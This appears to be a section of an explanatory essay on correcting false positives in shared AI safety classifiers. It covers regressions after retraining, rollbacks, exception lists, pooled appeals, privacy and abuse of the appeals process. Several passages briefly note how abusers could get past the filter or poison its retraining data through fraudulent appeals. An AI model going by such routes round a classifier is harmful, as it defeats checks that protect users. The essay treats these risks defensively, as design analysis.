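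Retraining can fix a whole kind of error, but a lower overall error rate may hide new mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 10,000 out of a million harmless texts, and its replacement wrongly blocks 8,000. If the two versions have 6,000 of these errors in common, the update unblocks 4,000 texts and blocks 2,000 that used to get through. An operator can look for such reversals by keeping every text whose classification it has corrected and testing each new version on them.

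The collection needs enough examples of each kind. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of therapy transcripts, the chance that 300 independent transcripts would all pass would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean passes are fairly good evidence that the false positive rate is below 1%, but 20 are very little evidence of that.

Returning to an earlier version makes sense when an update has caused a sudden wave of wrong blocks, but it also undoes whatever the update fixed. If the new version detected a popular trick for evading the filter, that trick will work again until the operator releases a repaired version.

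### How a correction reaches deployers

With a hosted classifier, an exception or a new version can take effect at the next query, though deployers that have pinned an older version won't get the new weights. The correction also doesn't reverse decisions already made. If an app suspended a student's account after several wrong flags, the account stays suspended until the app reviews those flags.

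A deployer can check for unannounced changes to its classifier by sending it the same set of texts every day and comparing the scores. *Longitudinal Monitoring* did something similar with AI models on a larger scale.

A downloaded guard model gets the supplier's corrections only when the deployer installs them. If 10% of the deployers still running an old version replace it each month, 28% of the original group (0.9¹²) will still be running it after a year. Deployers that fine-tuned the old model have to repeat that work on the new one.

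A supplier could borrow a method from email blacklists and publish a small list of exceptions, separate from the model, that each copy downloads once a day. Old copies would receive urgent corrections without new weights. The supplier would have to maintain the list for years for a model it may have given away, and deployers would have to trust the supplier not to exempt something dangerous. A public list would also show abusers which texts get past the filter, though hashes would reveal less than embeddings.

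An installed copy of a classifier could also warn its administrator when it is more than a year old. A warning would do much less harm than listing every address, as some blacklist operators did to drive away old subscribers.

### What twenty deployers would learn by pooling appeals

A classifier's operator can't correct an error without learning of it. Suppose twenty deployers use the same classifier, and each checks 100,000 harmless outputs a day. At a false positive rate of 1%, each deployer wrongly blocks 1,000 outputs a day, or 20,000 in total. If users appeal against 1% of these blocks, each deployer receives ten appeals a day, but the operator receives none unless deployers forward them.

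An estimated appeal rate of 1% may be too high. Only about 3.5% of people Anthropic banned in 2026 appealed, and losing an account is much worse than losing an answer.

Now suppose 5% of the wrong blocks concern clinical facts about overdoses, and someone investigates a subject after 20 appeals about it.

| | One deployer | All twenty together |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks a day | 1,000 | 20,000 |
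| Appeals a day | 10 | 200 |
| Appeals a day about clinical facts | 0.5 | 10 |
| Days until the 20th such appeal | 40 | 2 |

A single deployer would see one clinical appeal every other day, mixed in with about twenty others. Its staff would probably restore each answer and move on, as Meta's reviewers did with copies of the Colombian police cartoon. The operator, receiving appeals from all twenty deployers, would see a pattern within two days. Even if only five of them forwarded their appeals, the operator would have 20 clinical appeals in eight days.

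Pooling appeals also helps find the cause. If clinical appeals come from all twenty deployers, the classifier is probably at fault. If they come only from the three with the lowest thresholds, those deployers may be able to solve the problem themselves.

A random sample of blocked outputs can also supply this information. If 0.1% of all outputs are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of those, the twenty deployers also make about 1,800 correct blocks a day. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen blocked outputs would then find about 92 mistakes, four or five of them clinical. That is nearly half as many clinical examples as all the appeals would supply, and the review would take perhaps a day. The sample would also include outputs blocked for people who don't know they can appeal. But an appeal comes with an explanation of why the text is harmless, and possibly permission to read it.

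### The privacy cost

Appealed texts are often sensitive, since wrong blocks cluster around subjects like illness, sex and violence. A clinician who appeals over a therapy transcript may be willing to share it, but the patient in the transcript has much more to lose. If the deployer runs a downloaded copy of the classifier, forwarding the appeal would also show the operator a text it had never seen. Deployers may also object for commercial reasons, because some operators sell competing AI products and could learn what a rival's customers are asking.

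Sending less information protects people's privacy but makes the appeals less useful. A hash lets the operator count identical texts, which hardly helps if every AI answer is worded differently. The category and score would show that self-harm appeals are rising but not that clinical answers are the reason. Embeddings would let the operator group similar appeals, but they can reveal a lot about the original text.

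Deployers could forward appeals in two stages. At first they would send only the category, the score, the classifier's version, the result of the appeal and a short subject label such as "medicine". The operator would ask for texts only after 20 successful appeals on one subject from at least three deployers. In the example, if most of the appeals succeed, the operator would notice the clinical problem within a few days. It would then need to read perhaps 20 texts, from users who had agreed to share them, instead of 200 a day.

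### Appeals from abusers

People who want harmful answers can appeal too. If 20 similar appeals were enough to create an exception automatically, one person with 20 accounts could create one. Requiring the appeals to come from several deployers would make this harder, but a determined group could still open accounts on several products.

Email blacklists can remove addresses with "no questions asked" because their detectors soon relist any address that is still sending spam. But a safety classifier never rechecks an exempted text, so nothing catches a wrong exemption. Someone therefore has to read the text before the operator exempts it, and the exemption should expire unless a later review renews it.

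Suppose abusers add 200 appeals a day to the 200 honest ones, and reviewers accept 90% of the honest appeals and 2% of the abusive ones. Each day they would approve 180 harmless texts and four harmful ones. Exempting only those exact texts from blocking would let through just four harmful texts, but retraining the classifier on them as "harmless" examples could make it accept many others, and abusers would have picked them for that purpose. If a second reviewer with the same error rates, judging independently, also had to agree, approvals of harmful texts would fall to about one every 12 days, while 162 honest appeals a day would still succeed. That seems worthwhile for retraining data, but it is too slow and expensive for every blocked answer.

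OpenAI warns that misusing its complaints process, for instance by submitting manifestly unfounded notices, may lead to action against the user. Some penalty is probably necessary, but a student who has just received a warning about self-harm may decide not to risk an appeal. A limit on how many appeals each account can file would deter mass filing without punishing someone for being wrong once.

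The operator needs to be more careful than the deployer, because a mistaken exemption in the shared classifier affects all twenty products, whereas an answer the study app releases by mistake reaches one person. The app can therefore give the student the benefit of the doubt the same afternoon, while the operator takes a week to test a change for everyone else.
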